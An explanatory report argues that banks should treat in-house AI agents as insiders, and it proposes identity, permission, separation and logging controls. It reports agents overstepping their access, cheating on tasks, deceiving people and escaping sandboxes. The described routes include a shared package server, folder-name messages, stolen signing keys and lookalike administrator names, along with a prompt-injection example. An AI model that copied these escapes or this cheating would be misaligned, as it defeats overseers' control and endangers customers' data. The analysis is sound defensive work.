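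Other firms allow customers' agents but set their own limits on what they can do. Scalable Capital, a German bank, began letting customers connect models such as ChatGPT and Claude in August. Customers have to approve each trade, and the models can't make payments or withdraw money. Robinhood allows more, including credit card purchases without approval each time. Customers may want such services. According to PYMNTS, 37% of the heaviest AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances, although that group is hardly typical of bank customers.

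### When the agent is already inside

A bank blocks an outside agent by recognising it when it tries to log in. The loan-file agent at the invented bank never uses the customer log-in page. It uses credentials from the bank and opens only files it has permission to open, so even a perfect filter for outside agents would not detect it. It could also do more damage, because it may be able to read the records of thousands of borrowers, while an outside agent with one customer's password can reach only that customer's accounts.

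JPMorgan is giving its own agents more freedom while keeping outside agents out. In June it planned to introduce agents later in the year that could work for hours without human input, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026). The two policies are consistent because the bank can restrict what its own agents open, record what they do and cut them off, but can do little of this with Muse. However, it has to build those controls itself. In March, the bank wrote that the challenge was "no longer securing models" but securing agents in interconnected environments, as quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

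The same agent can be internal to one organisation and external to another. Hugging Face could lock out OpenAI's agents, but they were already operating inside OpenAI with the company's permission.

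## The case for treating an agent as an insider

An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, and insider risk is the risk that such a person causes harm. A log-in page does little against insiders, because they have the password. Banks have long managed this risk among their own staff, such as tellers who handle cash.

Security specialists were comparing AI agents to insiders before the July break-in. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published guidance on monitoring capable agents much as a security team monitors employees with privileged access, according to the AI-in-finance newsletter ai4fis (*Treat an agent like an inside threat*, 2026). In August, *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) made the same comparison based on the break-in, arguing that agents can use legitimate credentials and improvise.

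### What kind of insider an agent resembles

A malicious insider intends to do harm or profit from it, like a clerk who sells customers' account details. A careless insider breaks a rule without thinking, for instance by emailing customer data to the wrong address. A compromised insider is an honest employee whose password was stolen or who was tricked into helping a criminal.

Criminals can compromise an agent too. A loan applicant could hide a line of text in a bank statement that tells the loan-file agent to mark the file as complete. The agent would read that line with the rest of the document and might follow it as if the loan officer had typed it. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* lists this trick, known as indirect prompt injection, among the risks that can emerge once an agent is in use. Models differ greatly in how well they resist it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat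 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against one Nvidia model in tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant.

OpenAI's agents in July were trying to satisfy a test. Nobody had tricked them, and they had no grudge against Hugging Face, so they were not malicious in the usual sense. "Careless" describes them even less well, because many of them wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and then carried on. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, saw similar behaviour in its own hacking exercises. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions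 as acceptable.

The closest human parallel is an employee who breaks rules to meet a target. In 2016, US authorities fined Wells Fargo $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales goals had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Most of those employees probably didn't want to hurt customers, but accounts nobody had asked for still counted towards their goals. Reward hacking works in much the same way, because an agent can pass a check on its result even if it broke rules to get it. A bank that monitors its staff for debts or resentment would miss this kind of insider, whether human or AI.

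Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that talk of agents going rogue is unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The complaint about the word is fair, but the case for insider controls rests on what an agent can access and how often it oversteps. A bank can measure both without deciding whether the agent intended to overstep.

### The argument

The case for insider controls has four premises:

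1. A bank's in-house agents have legitimate access to its systems.
2. Capable agents sometimes take harmful, unauthorised steps to finish a task, without malice or an outside attacker.
3. Testing before use does not reveal all such behaviour.
4. What happened in an AI company's laboratory can happen in a bank.

If all four are true, a bank should apply to its agents the controls it applies to trusted staff.

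The first premise is hardly in dispute, since the loan-file agent needs to open customer records to do its job. OpenAI's experience also shows that agents can use modest access to do much more than intended. The company gave its agents a shared credential for the package server so they could fetch software. According to OpenAI, agents built their first message board with that credential alone, without exploiting any flaw. In late June they used the same credential to help gain administrator rights, which worked because the server wrongly accepted a forged token that they submitted alongside a genuine one.

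JPMorgan Chase points out that, unlike older software with credentials, an agent selects its own tools, systems and actions. An agent that can read only public documents isn't really an insider, so the strength of the case for treating an agent as one depends on what the bank lets it access.

### How often agents overstep

In September, Crosman (2026) told bankers in *11 ways banks can counter the threat of AI agent swarms* that recent analyses had found non-malicious agents launching attacks unprompted. The evaluation organisation METR keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. By mid-2026 it had 44 entries, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases establish that agents do overstep, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

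Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does give rates. Its reward-hacking test uses ordinary tasks, which makes it more relevant to a bank than a hacking test. It covers 20 models, each run through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. According to Faisal, an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

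OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Even the lowest rate matters at a bank's scale. If the loan-file agent cheated in 0.8% of runs, it would cheat on about 80 of every 10,000 files. The real figure would probably be lower, because many loan files don't offer the kind of shortcut that a test of cheating must include. Some of the cheating would also be harmless. But the choice of model matters a great deal, and a bank that picked one of the models that cheated most would have a problem every day.

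The AI Security Institute's July study of cheating tested five models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or took a prohibited action. All five cheated, though the researchers had not prompted any of them to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time when the researchers asked them about it afterwards. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. For a bank, the models' answers afterwards are perhaps the more worrying result, since they suggest that asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

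Misbehaviour can also spread between agents. OpenAI found that some agents in training wrote notes into shared systems, often just to store information for themselves. Other agents sometimes found the notes and began using the same system to collaborate without permission. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This matters to banks that split one job among several agents, as Capgemini does with know-your-customer checks. If a document-reading agent saves a working password where the others can read it, they may start using it too.

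An agent that tries to exceed its access does little harm if it fails, so capability matters as well as behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers reviewed its security and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth.

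The test was easier for the models than a bank would be. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The models were also told to attack, so the test did not measure what they would do unasked. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that took part in the July break-in, failed every run on the same network. Within five months OpenAI had models that were far better at this. Its newest model also has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, so greater capability has not meant more frequent cheating there, but a rare lapse by a more capable model could do more damage.

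### What tests can miss

Testing can miss an agent's misbehaviour partly because the misbehaviour may be rare. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* test runs show no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, 500 tests have a 61% chance of missing it. The bank would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. If an agent with this fault passed the tests and then prepared 100,000 files a year, it would misbehave about 100 times a year.

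That calculation assumes that the agent meets the same conditions in use as in tests, which is doubtful. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. A bank may test the loan-file agent on incomplete applications but never when the document server is down.

AI companies can miss problems in their own models even though they can read the models' reasoning. OpenAI discovered some of the ways its models had gamed their training tasks only when it reviewed old records after the break-in. A bank usually knows less about a model than the company that trained it. JPMorgan Chase acknowledges that it depends on these companies and says that testing before deployment may not be enough for agents with more autonomy or greater risk.

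Ordinary software also reaches customers with faults that testing missed, and banks rely on it anyway. The third premise supports watching agents in use, but it can't justify special treatment without the second, because an untested situation is more dangerous when the program can invent a response to it.

### From the laboratory to the bank

No bank had suffered a similar incident by late November, so the fourth premise depends on inference from laboratories, and there are good reasons to doubt that inference. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, told its agents to hack and mostly used an internal prototype that no bank can buy. OpenAI calls the break-in an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for very long periods, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

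OpenAI also argues that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour. One of these is auto-review, in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

The best evidence for treating an agent as an insider comes from an incident two months before the break-in, when an agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to several files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent reasoned at length about ways round the problem and then tried to compromise the package server,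 one of the few tools it could reach. It attempted a server-side request forgery, which means tricking a server into fetching something that the attacker can't fetch directly, but the attempt failed.

Other agents reacted to ordinary obstacles in similar ways. On 12 May, one that needed a protein database file left a note on the package server asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, another agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with a user's credential that had been exposed online. In a further training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a test version of a social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take full control of the machine and changed the time, for which it received a reward.

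Bank work is full of such obstacles. A borrower's tax return may sit behind an expired link, or in a folder that the loan-file agent has no permission to open. A well-behaved agent would report the document as missing, but one that behaved like the agent on 8 May would look for another way in, perhaps using a loan officer's saved password. The finished file would look complete, so the officer would have no reason to ask how the agent got the tax return. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an unexpected step towards an assigned goal can be hard for a bank to spot in real time, and that the damage can compound as the agent carries on.

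The objection that the agents were only doing what a hacking test required does not apply to the May cases, but the other objections do. These agents were still in training, when a model tries out many approaches and is not yet a finished product, and research systems often lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in only somewhat weakens the objection about the prototype. One agent using this commercial model ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and another read ten protected rows of a dataset. But the first was reproducing an attack that agents had already used, and the second took its credential from the message board. Their actions show that the commercial model would join an attack, but they are weaker evidence that it would have started one by itself.

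*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Moody counts three major escapes by September. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks, and some posed as its administrator by using a username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. In another, agents in an AI Security Institute test invented human identities and used them to deceive people. These are worrying precedents for a bank that wants to notice when an agent is acting as an employee. But the agents belonged to AI companies or were in a security test, and none was doing routine work for an ordinary business.

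The objection about safeguards is the strongest, but those safeguards would protect banks less than they first appear to. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured depended on the instructions and software of its own products, such as its coding tool Codex. A bank that builds an agent on a purchased model writes its own instructions and software, so it can't assume the same improvement. OpenAI recommends auto-review to Codex customers, and a bank with its own software would need an equivalent. OpenAI's filters target dangerous hacking tasks, so they would be unlikely to stop a request to assemble a loan file, although the agent's later actions might trigger them.

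Bank agents also work for shorter periods than OpenAI's test agents did, though that difference may be shrinking. OpenAI let some of its test agents reason for far longer than its products allow, which made them more likely to join the message board. A bank agent that spends two minutes on a file has less opportunity to stray from its task. JPMorgan's plan for agents that work for hours without human input would remove part of that protection.

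It is also debatable how much the low-stakes evidence reveals about behaviour when the stakes are high. Cawley (2026) gives the worrying answer in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. According to Faisal, Anthropic published some support for this in August, finding that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But a model may be more careful when a mistake would obviously hurt someone, and a test with trivial stakes can't settle whether it would be.

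The fourth premise is therefore convincing in a modest form. An attack like July's, with hundreds of a bank's own agents cooperating for days, looks unlikely with commercial models and normal safeguards. It is quite plausible that a single agent would use a password it should not have to finish a routine job. Banks already apply this sort of reasoning to people when they count every teller's till, even though very few tellers steal.

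### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

An agent can misuse legitimate access, but it does not follow that every control designed for people will work on it. BNY has used the term "digital employees", whereas JPMorgan Chase advises against framing agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan accepts that some practices may resemble controls on staff, but wants firms to focus on the purpose of those practices, such as knowing who or what took an action. It also wants a named person to answer for each agent. This is sensible, because people can more easily disown software's mistakes when the software is called an employee.

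| Control on staff | Why it works on people | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited to the job | People can't misuse what they can't reach | Yes |
| Records of who did what | Investigators can trace harm to a person | Yes, if each agent has its own identity |
| Background checks and probation | Past conduct is a guide to future conduct | Partly, through testing, and only for the version tested |
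| A second person's approval | Two people seldom make the same mistake or agree to cheat | Yes, if the approver is a person; doubtful if it is a copy of the same model |
| Periodic review by a manager | Most problems build up over weeks | Only if the bank also has much faster checks |
| Compulsory leave | Some frauds collapse without daily attention | Hardly; an agent's work can continue through other copies |
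| Dismissal and prosecution | People fear losing their job or freedom | No |

Dismissal removes a dangerous agent. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in, and it moved the remaining copies to restricted storage. But while seeing a colleague dismissed may deter an employee, removing one model doesn't change how another behaves unless its developer trains it in response. Deterrence can still work on the people who choose an agent's permissions, which is another reason to name one of them as responsible.

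An agent can act too quickly for controls that depend on someone noticing in time. On the machines that OpenAI's agents controlled at Hugging Face, a script checked for new commands every five seconds. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, an agent that started at nine in the morning would control the network before half past two. A manager who reviewed its activity every Friday would find out too late to stop it. Requiring approval for each risky step avoids this problem, but only if the approver has time to read the request.

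Bank staff rarely all make the same mistake at once, but copies of an agent can. If the model behind the loan-file agent misunderstands a rule, every copy is likely to make the same mistake on the same day. Shared mistakes also weaken the practice of having one worker check another's work. Suppose a preparer and a checker each miss a certain problem 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in one case in 10,000. If the checker is a copy of the preparer and fails on exactly the same cases, both miss it in one case in 100, so the second check adds nothing. JPMorgan Chase accordingly advises firms to consider avoiding implicit trust between agents.

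A vendor can also change the model behind an agent, and the agent's behavior can then change overnight, as a person's seldom does. In effect, the bank has a new employee using the old one's log-in. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The next change might not be an improvement, and a bank's tests of the old version would not reveal the difference. JPMorgan Chase asks firms to plan for supplier updates that change how an agent behaves.

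In other respects, agents are easier to supervise than people. A bank can test an agent on 3,000 invented loan files before it deals with a real customer, far more than any loan officer would agree to. The bank can also withdraw an agent's access on suspicion alone, without a disciplinary hearing. And the agents in OpenAI's tests often wrote that they were about to break a rule, which dishonest employees rarely do.

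## Identity, permissions and separation from critical systems

Limiting access to what the job requires is the easiest of banks' staff controls to apply to agents. It has three parts: the agent's identity, what it is permitted to do, and its separation from critical systems, which determines what it could still reach if its permissions failed.

Suppose the loan-file agent at the invented bank finds a loan officer's saved password and logs in with it. The bank's systems now identify the agent as the officer, so it has all of the officer's permissions, even if the bank gave the agent few of its own. But if the agent's machine has no network connection to the payment system, the agent can't use the password there.

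### Giving an agent an identity

Two of Reuters' sources say that banks are bringing agents into their existing identity and access management programmes. Reuters doesn't describe the steps, but such programmes work in much the same way at most large organisations. For the loan-file agent, the bank would:

1. Register the agent under a name that no person or other program uses, and record its purpose, its tools and the model it runs on.
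2. Name an employee who approves the agent's permissions and answers for what it does.
3. Issue a credential that expires quickly, perhaps after 15 minutes. The agent's software has to prove that it is the registered program each time it requests a new one.
4. Check the credential whenever the agent asks to open a record or change a file.
5. Review the permissions every few months, and withdraw them when the bank retires the agent or gives it a different job.

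The named employee matters most when an agent is no longer in use. When a loan officer resigns, the personnel department tells the technology department to close the officer's accounts. No resignation prompts this step for an agent, so a forgotten agent can keep its access for years unless someone is responsible for closing it.

Credentials that expire quickly do less damage if they leak. In July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and they still worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 9 July OpenAI's package server issued anonymous access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords, that were valid for a year.

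Short token lifetimes do not protect a system if an agent steals its signing key, which the system uses to mark tokens as genuine. Agents obtained the package server's signing key on 13 July. The agents that recovered stored keys six days later could have made themselves a new administrator token whenever one expired. In September, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards agency, finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026).

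A register of agents also has to match the accounts that exist. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created for themselves. A bank could find such accounts by regularly comparing its register with the accounts on each system, and could treat any account without an owner as a possible break-in.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase says an agent can have an independent identity, represent a particular person, or act as a privileged part of the computer system. The loan-file agent would need an independent identity if it worked through new applications overnight. If an officer started it for one application, it would represent that officer and should never open a file that the officer could not. BNY's patching agent, which writes changes to the bank's own software, comes closest to being a privileged part of the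 system.

### Agents that use an employee's credentials

An agent that logs in as an employee bypasses most of these controls. It gains access the bank never gave it, and its actions are recorded as the employee's. Disabling the agent's own account doesn't end this access, because the employee's account still works.

The News International describes banks as still studying how to detect such log-ins. The difficulty depends largely on where the agent runs. Loan officers have no reason to log in from the server that runs the loan-file agent, so the bank can simply refuse staff passwords from that machine.

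An agent on an employee's own computer is much harder to spot. A coding assistant may work inside a session that the programmer has already opened, on the usual machine, at the usual time and with the usual files. Requiring a physical security key at log-in doesn't help, because the programmer has already used it. The bank can only look for differences in behaviour, such as opening 40 files in a minute, but programmers' ordinary scripts do this too. Even if the detector wrongly flags each employee only once in 200 working days, the security team at a bank with 20,000 employees gets 100 false alarms a day.

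The bank can simplify the problem by giving agents no legitimate reason to use an employee's password. Under a method called delegation, an officer logs in and approves a task, and the agent receives its own token, which names both the agent and the officer. The bank's systems then let the agent do only what both it and the officer are permitted to do. For example, an agent without permission to approve loans can't approve one, even if the officer can.

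*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes exploring how access systems could distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user it works for. One standard it considers is OAuth 2.0, which lets someone grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The paper leaves open how best to handle delegated authority and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions.

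Under delegation, any agent that uses a staff password is breaking the rules, so investigators don't have to ask whether the employee agreed to it. Delegation doesn't stop an agent from using a password it finds.

### Permissions when nobody can list the agent's needs

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. For the loan-file agent, the permissions might look like this:

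| Access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Read | The application the officer has chosen, the applicant's customer records and the documents the applicant sent |
| Write | A draft summary and a list of missing documents, in that application's file only |
| Never | Other customers' records, the loan decision, payments, stored passwords, activity records and the agent's own permissions |

These limits apply to one application at a time. When the officer enters an application number, the bank issues a credential that opens only that applicant's records. If an instruction hidden in a bank statement then takes over the agent, the agent can expose the data of one borrower instead of thousands.

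Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows an agent's steps in advance. Suppose a loan applicant's business partner has guaranteed the loan and is also a customer of the bank. The agent needs the partner's records to complete the file, but its permissions don't cover them because nobody foresaw the need. The bank could let the agent read all customers' records, but that would defeat the purpose of least privilege. If the bank refuses access, the agent may look for another way in, as OpenAI's agents did in May when they could not open the files they needed.

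Strict permissions can therefore create obstacles that lead an agent to misbehave. This is a reason to give the agent an approved way to request more access and not to rely on permissions alone. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they don't answer the question.

JPMorgan Chase's approach leaves part of the decision until the agent is about to act. For agents with more autonomy or greater risk, the bank suggests that firms consider checking each proposed action against the agent's purpose and the authority behind it. A program outside the agent could confirm that the partner is a guarantor, then open the partner's records for this one task. If it could not, it would refer the question to the loan officer. JPMorgan Chase also suggests prohibiting some actions and requiring approval from one or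 two people for others, depending on how sensitive they are and whether the bank can reverse them.

Such a check works only if the information it uses is reliable. If the program relied on the application form, a dishonest applicant could name a stranger as guarantor and have the agent add the stranger's details to the file. JPMorgan Chase advises against implicitly trusting content that an agent retrieves. Here the bank would need something the applicant can't write, such as a signed guarantee that an employee has checked and recorded.

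Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. JPMorgan Chase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026), a blog post from March, calls for lighter safeguards on confined agents that only read, and much stronger ones on agents with the "lethal trifecta", which means they process untrusted material, have access to sensitive data and can act externally. The loan-file agent already reads applicants' documents and confidential records. If the bank also let it email applicants about missing documents, it would have all three, and an instruction hidden in a document could make it send a borrower's records to a criminal. The bank could reduce that risk by letting the agent choose only from standard messages, which another program would send to the address on file.

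Two episodes from the Hugging Face break-in show how much the details of permissions matter. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took control of one of the company's production workers and obtained temporary credentials. These let it read information about that machine and the program running there, but the system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. On another worker, an agent using the research model found a token that could read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's access-management tool. It used the secret to list about 54 destinations and gain administrator-level read access to a cluster.

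The second agent used permissions that Hugging Face had given to its own software. A bank that carefully limits its agents' accounts could have the same problem if an agent obtains an older program's credentials. Least privilege for agents therefore requires reviewing other accounts too, including any the bank created long before it had agents.

### Keeping agents away from critical systems

Four of Reuters' sources mention separating agents from critical systems. Reuters doesn't define "critical systems", but the term probably covers payment systems and the ledger of account balances. It should also cover the systems that store passwords and set permissions, because an agent that controlled those could reach most of the others.

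The bank could separate the loan-file agent from critical systems by running it on machines that can connect to only a few network addresses. One of these might be a gateway, a program that checks the agent's request for a record and fetches the record from the database. The gateway holds the database password and adds it after the request has left the agent's machine, so the agent never has a password to misuse or share. This is one way to keep passwords out of agents' reach, a measure that only one Reuters source describes.

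For the isolated testing that two sources describe, the test copy of the loan-file agent should have its own credentials and no connection to the real database. But test and production environments often share supporting services because duplicating them costs money. A server that supplies software updates is easy to overlook because it contains no customer data. At OpenAI, such a server connected environments that the company meant to keep closed.

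### How a package server became a bridge

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, a kind of sandbox. Some tasks required software packages, and letting every container download them from public sites would have been risky, so the company supplied them through an internal package server. But containers that should have had no contact with one another could all reach that server, and it could reach the internet.

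The server carried the agents' messages and their requests to outside sites, and it could also have carried harmful software into other tests. Starting on 9 July, agents tried to make the server store their own software under the name of a trusted test program, and they eventually succeeded. Any test that requested the trusted program could then have received and run the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. At a bank where testing and production shared a package server, the same method could put an agent's code into a production system.

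Many of OpenAI's separate training and testing jobs also shared one credential for the package server. OpenAI could not tell from the credential alone which job was making a request, and it could not cancel the credential for one job without cutting off the rest.

OpenAI fixed the credential problem before the Hugging Face break-in. On 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. They were also leaving messages in folder names, so they no longer needed files to do so.

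The next day, an agent gained control of the machine hosting its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got around these controls by going through the package server, which they allowed it to use.

An agent can also use an approved website to reach unapproved ones. In May, agents in an unrelated workload had restricted internet access through a separate web cache service. They used exposed credentials to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site and sent a Google search through it. A bank that lets an agent visit a site where users can run their own programs may be giving the agent much more access than it intends.

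### Which bank measures would have helped

The table compares the measures that Reuters reports with the weaknesses at OpenAI. The number of sources is in brackets.

| Measure | Shared credential | Shared server | Unknown flaw in a permitted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access management (two) | Helps, if every agent has its own identity | Doesn't remove the connection | Doesn't prevent its use |
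| Fewer credentials and permissions (two) | Helps | Helps if fewer agents can use the server | May limit what the agent does next |
| Passwords out of reach (one) | Helps if a gateway holds the credential | Little effect | May limit what the agent does next |
| Isolated testing (two) | Helps if test credentials don't work elsewhere | Helps only if it includes supporting services | Can contain the agent if no permitted tool leads out |
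| Separation from critical systems (four) | Limits what the credential can open | Helps if the server has no route to those systems | Limits the damage |

The measures work best against the shared credential. A bank that registers each agent and issues its credentials separately would avoid that weakness and could cut off one agent without stopping the others. Protection against the shared server is harder to judge because the news reports don't say whether the banks also isolate supporting services. A test environment with no direct connection to production can still share a server with it.

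No measure in the table would reliably stop an agent from exploiting an unknown flaw in a tool it is allowed to use, because the agent has a valid identity and its connection to the tool is permitted. A check at the moment of action might catch the attempt, but only if the check can distinguish it from a normal request. Otherwise, the bank has to limit what the tool can reach. For example, if OpenAI's package server had been able to contact only a few approved software sites, agents that took control of it would still have needed a way past that limit.

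OpenAI has since removed the package server from the research environment involved and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. Network controls apply to that code both at the sandbox and across the wider cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service that certain tasks need. That service still needs monitoring because agents misused a similar one in May.

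These barriers help most when they can't all fail for the same reason. At Hugging Face, agents stole credentials for the company's private network and used them to connect an outside machine, which got them past network protections around the code repositories. The network separation depended on credentials, so stealing them defeated both safeguards. A bank should check whether one administrator password or one faulty program could open several barriers that look independent.

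Agents can escape a sandbox through a flaw that is already public. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one by adapting an existing attack on a recently published flaw in Linux, the operating system on the underlying machine. Faster patching could have closed that route, and it would also protect a bank against human intruders.

### What JPMorgan Chase and NIST offer so far

JPMorgan Chase has published more about controlling agents than the news reports reveal about any other bank. Its blog post appeared in March and its submission is dated 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the bank's ideas predate most of the reaction. The bank agrees with Reuters' sources on separate identities, limited access and containment. It goes further on authority, asking what action an agent may take, under what circumstances and on whose behalf.

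The submission says much less about what JPMorgan Chase actually does. The bank describes the framework as one "we are building today" and mostly lists practices that firms "should consider". It presents network segmentation as an option for riskier agents and says regulators should not read this as a requirement for any specific technical control. Some flexibility makes sense, since an agent that reads public documents doesn't need the same barriers as one that handles payments. But the bank was writing to an international body that influences regulation, and it has an interest in avoiding detailed rules. It also discusses tool servers mainly as services that might fail or change, and says little about the danger that they could provide a route out of a closed environment.

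NIST's work is more technical but unfinished. The February concept paper focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it fits banks' in-house agents well. Besides OAuth, it considers SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. NIST eventually aims to produce a practice guide with working examples that use commercial products.

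The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, which still described the demonstration project as "planned". Meanwhile, NIST has published blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for building such systems in October. Banks that tightened their controls this autumn therefore had established standards for parts of the job, but no finished NIST guide to combining them for agents.

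In the trade press article *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, Daly (2026) suggests that digital identities and agent management may address many of the problems with rogue agents. This is plausible for agents that share credentials or log in as employees. However, OpenAI's experience after 6 July is a reason for caution, because removing the shared credential left the package server in place and the agents found another way through it.

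## Records an agent cannot alter, and monitoring in use

An agent can get past its permissions without breaking anything that people would notice, so the activity record may be a bank's only way to learn what happened. Suppose the loan-file agent at the invented bank starts leaving some debts out of its summaries, which makes those applicants look safer than they are. A program could catch this by comparing the documents the agent opened with the ones its summaries mention. The bank could then use the record to find the files that need correcting and, if each entry kept the earlier text, restore it. Supervisors would want an account of what went wrong, and so would a borrower who disputed the bank's version. In March, JPMorgan Chase called for records that support audits, investigations and incident response.

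### Who writes the record

The easiest way to record an agent's actions is to have the agent's own software write them to a file. Most agents work this way, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), and a malicious tool can overwrite the file. The log is still useful because it can include the model's reasoning, which a gateway outside the agent does not capture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log that reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, along with its inputs, tool requests and results.

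A log that an agent keeps about itself can't establish that nothing went wrong, though it can contain good evidence against the agent. OpenAI's agents, for example, often wrote that they were about to break a rule. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) is therefore a little harsh when it calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence".

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this. Suppose every action in an agent's log for a month was proper. The log would be identical if the agent had also taken an improper action that the log omitted, so nobody who reads only the log can tell whether it did.

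Cryptography doesn't solve this problem. Many protected logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. But an action that was never logged leaves no mismatch, and anyone who controls the whole log can edit entries and recompute the chain to match. Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

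The bank could make its outside record at the gateway that fetches customer records for the loan-file agent:

1. The agent requests a record. The gateway notes the time, the agent's identity, the application number and whether it allowed the request.
2. The gateway sends this entry to a log server that accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones.
3. A separate team runs the log server, and the agent's machine has no credentials for it.
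4. Every hour, the server sends the latest fingerprint to another party, such as an outside auditor, so that even an administrator could not rewrite older entries unnoticed.
5. A program compares the gateway's entries with the agent's own log and reports any action that appears in only one of them.

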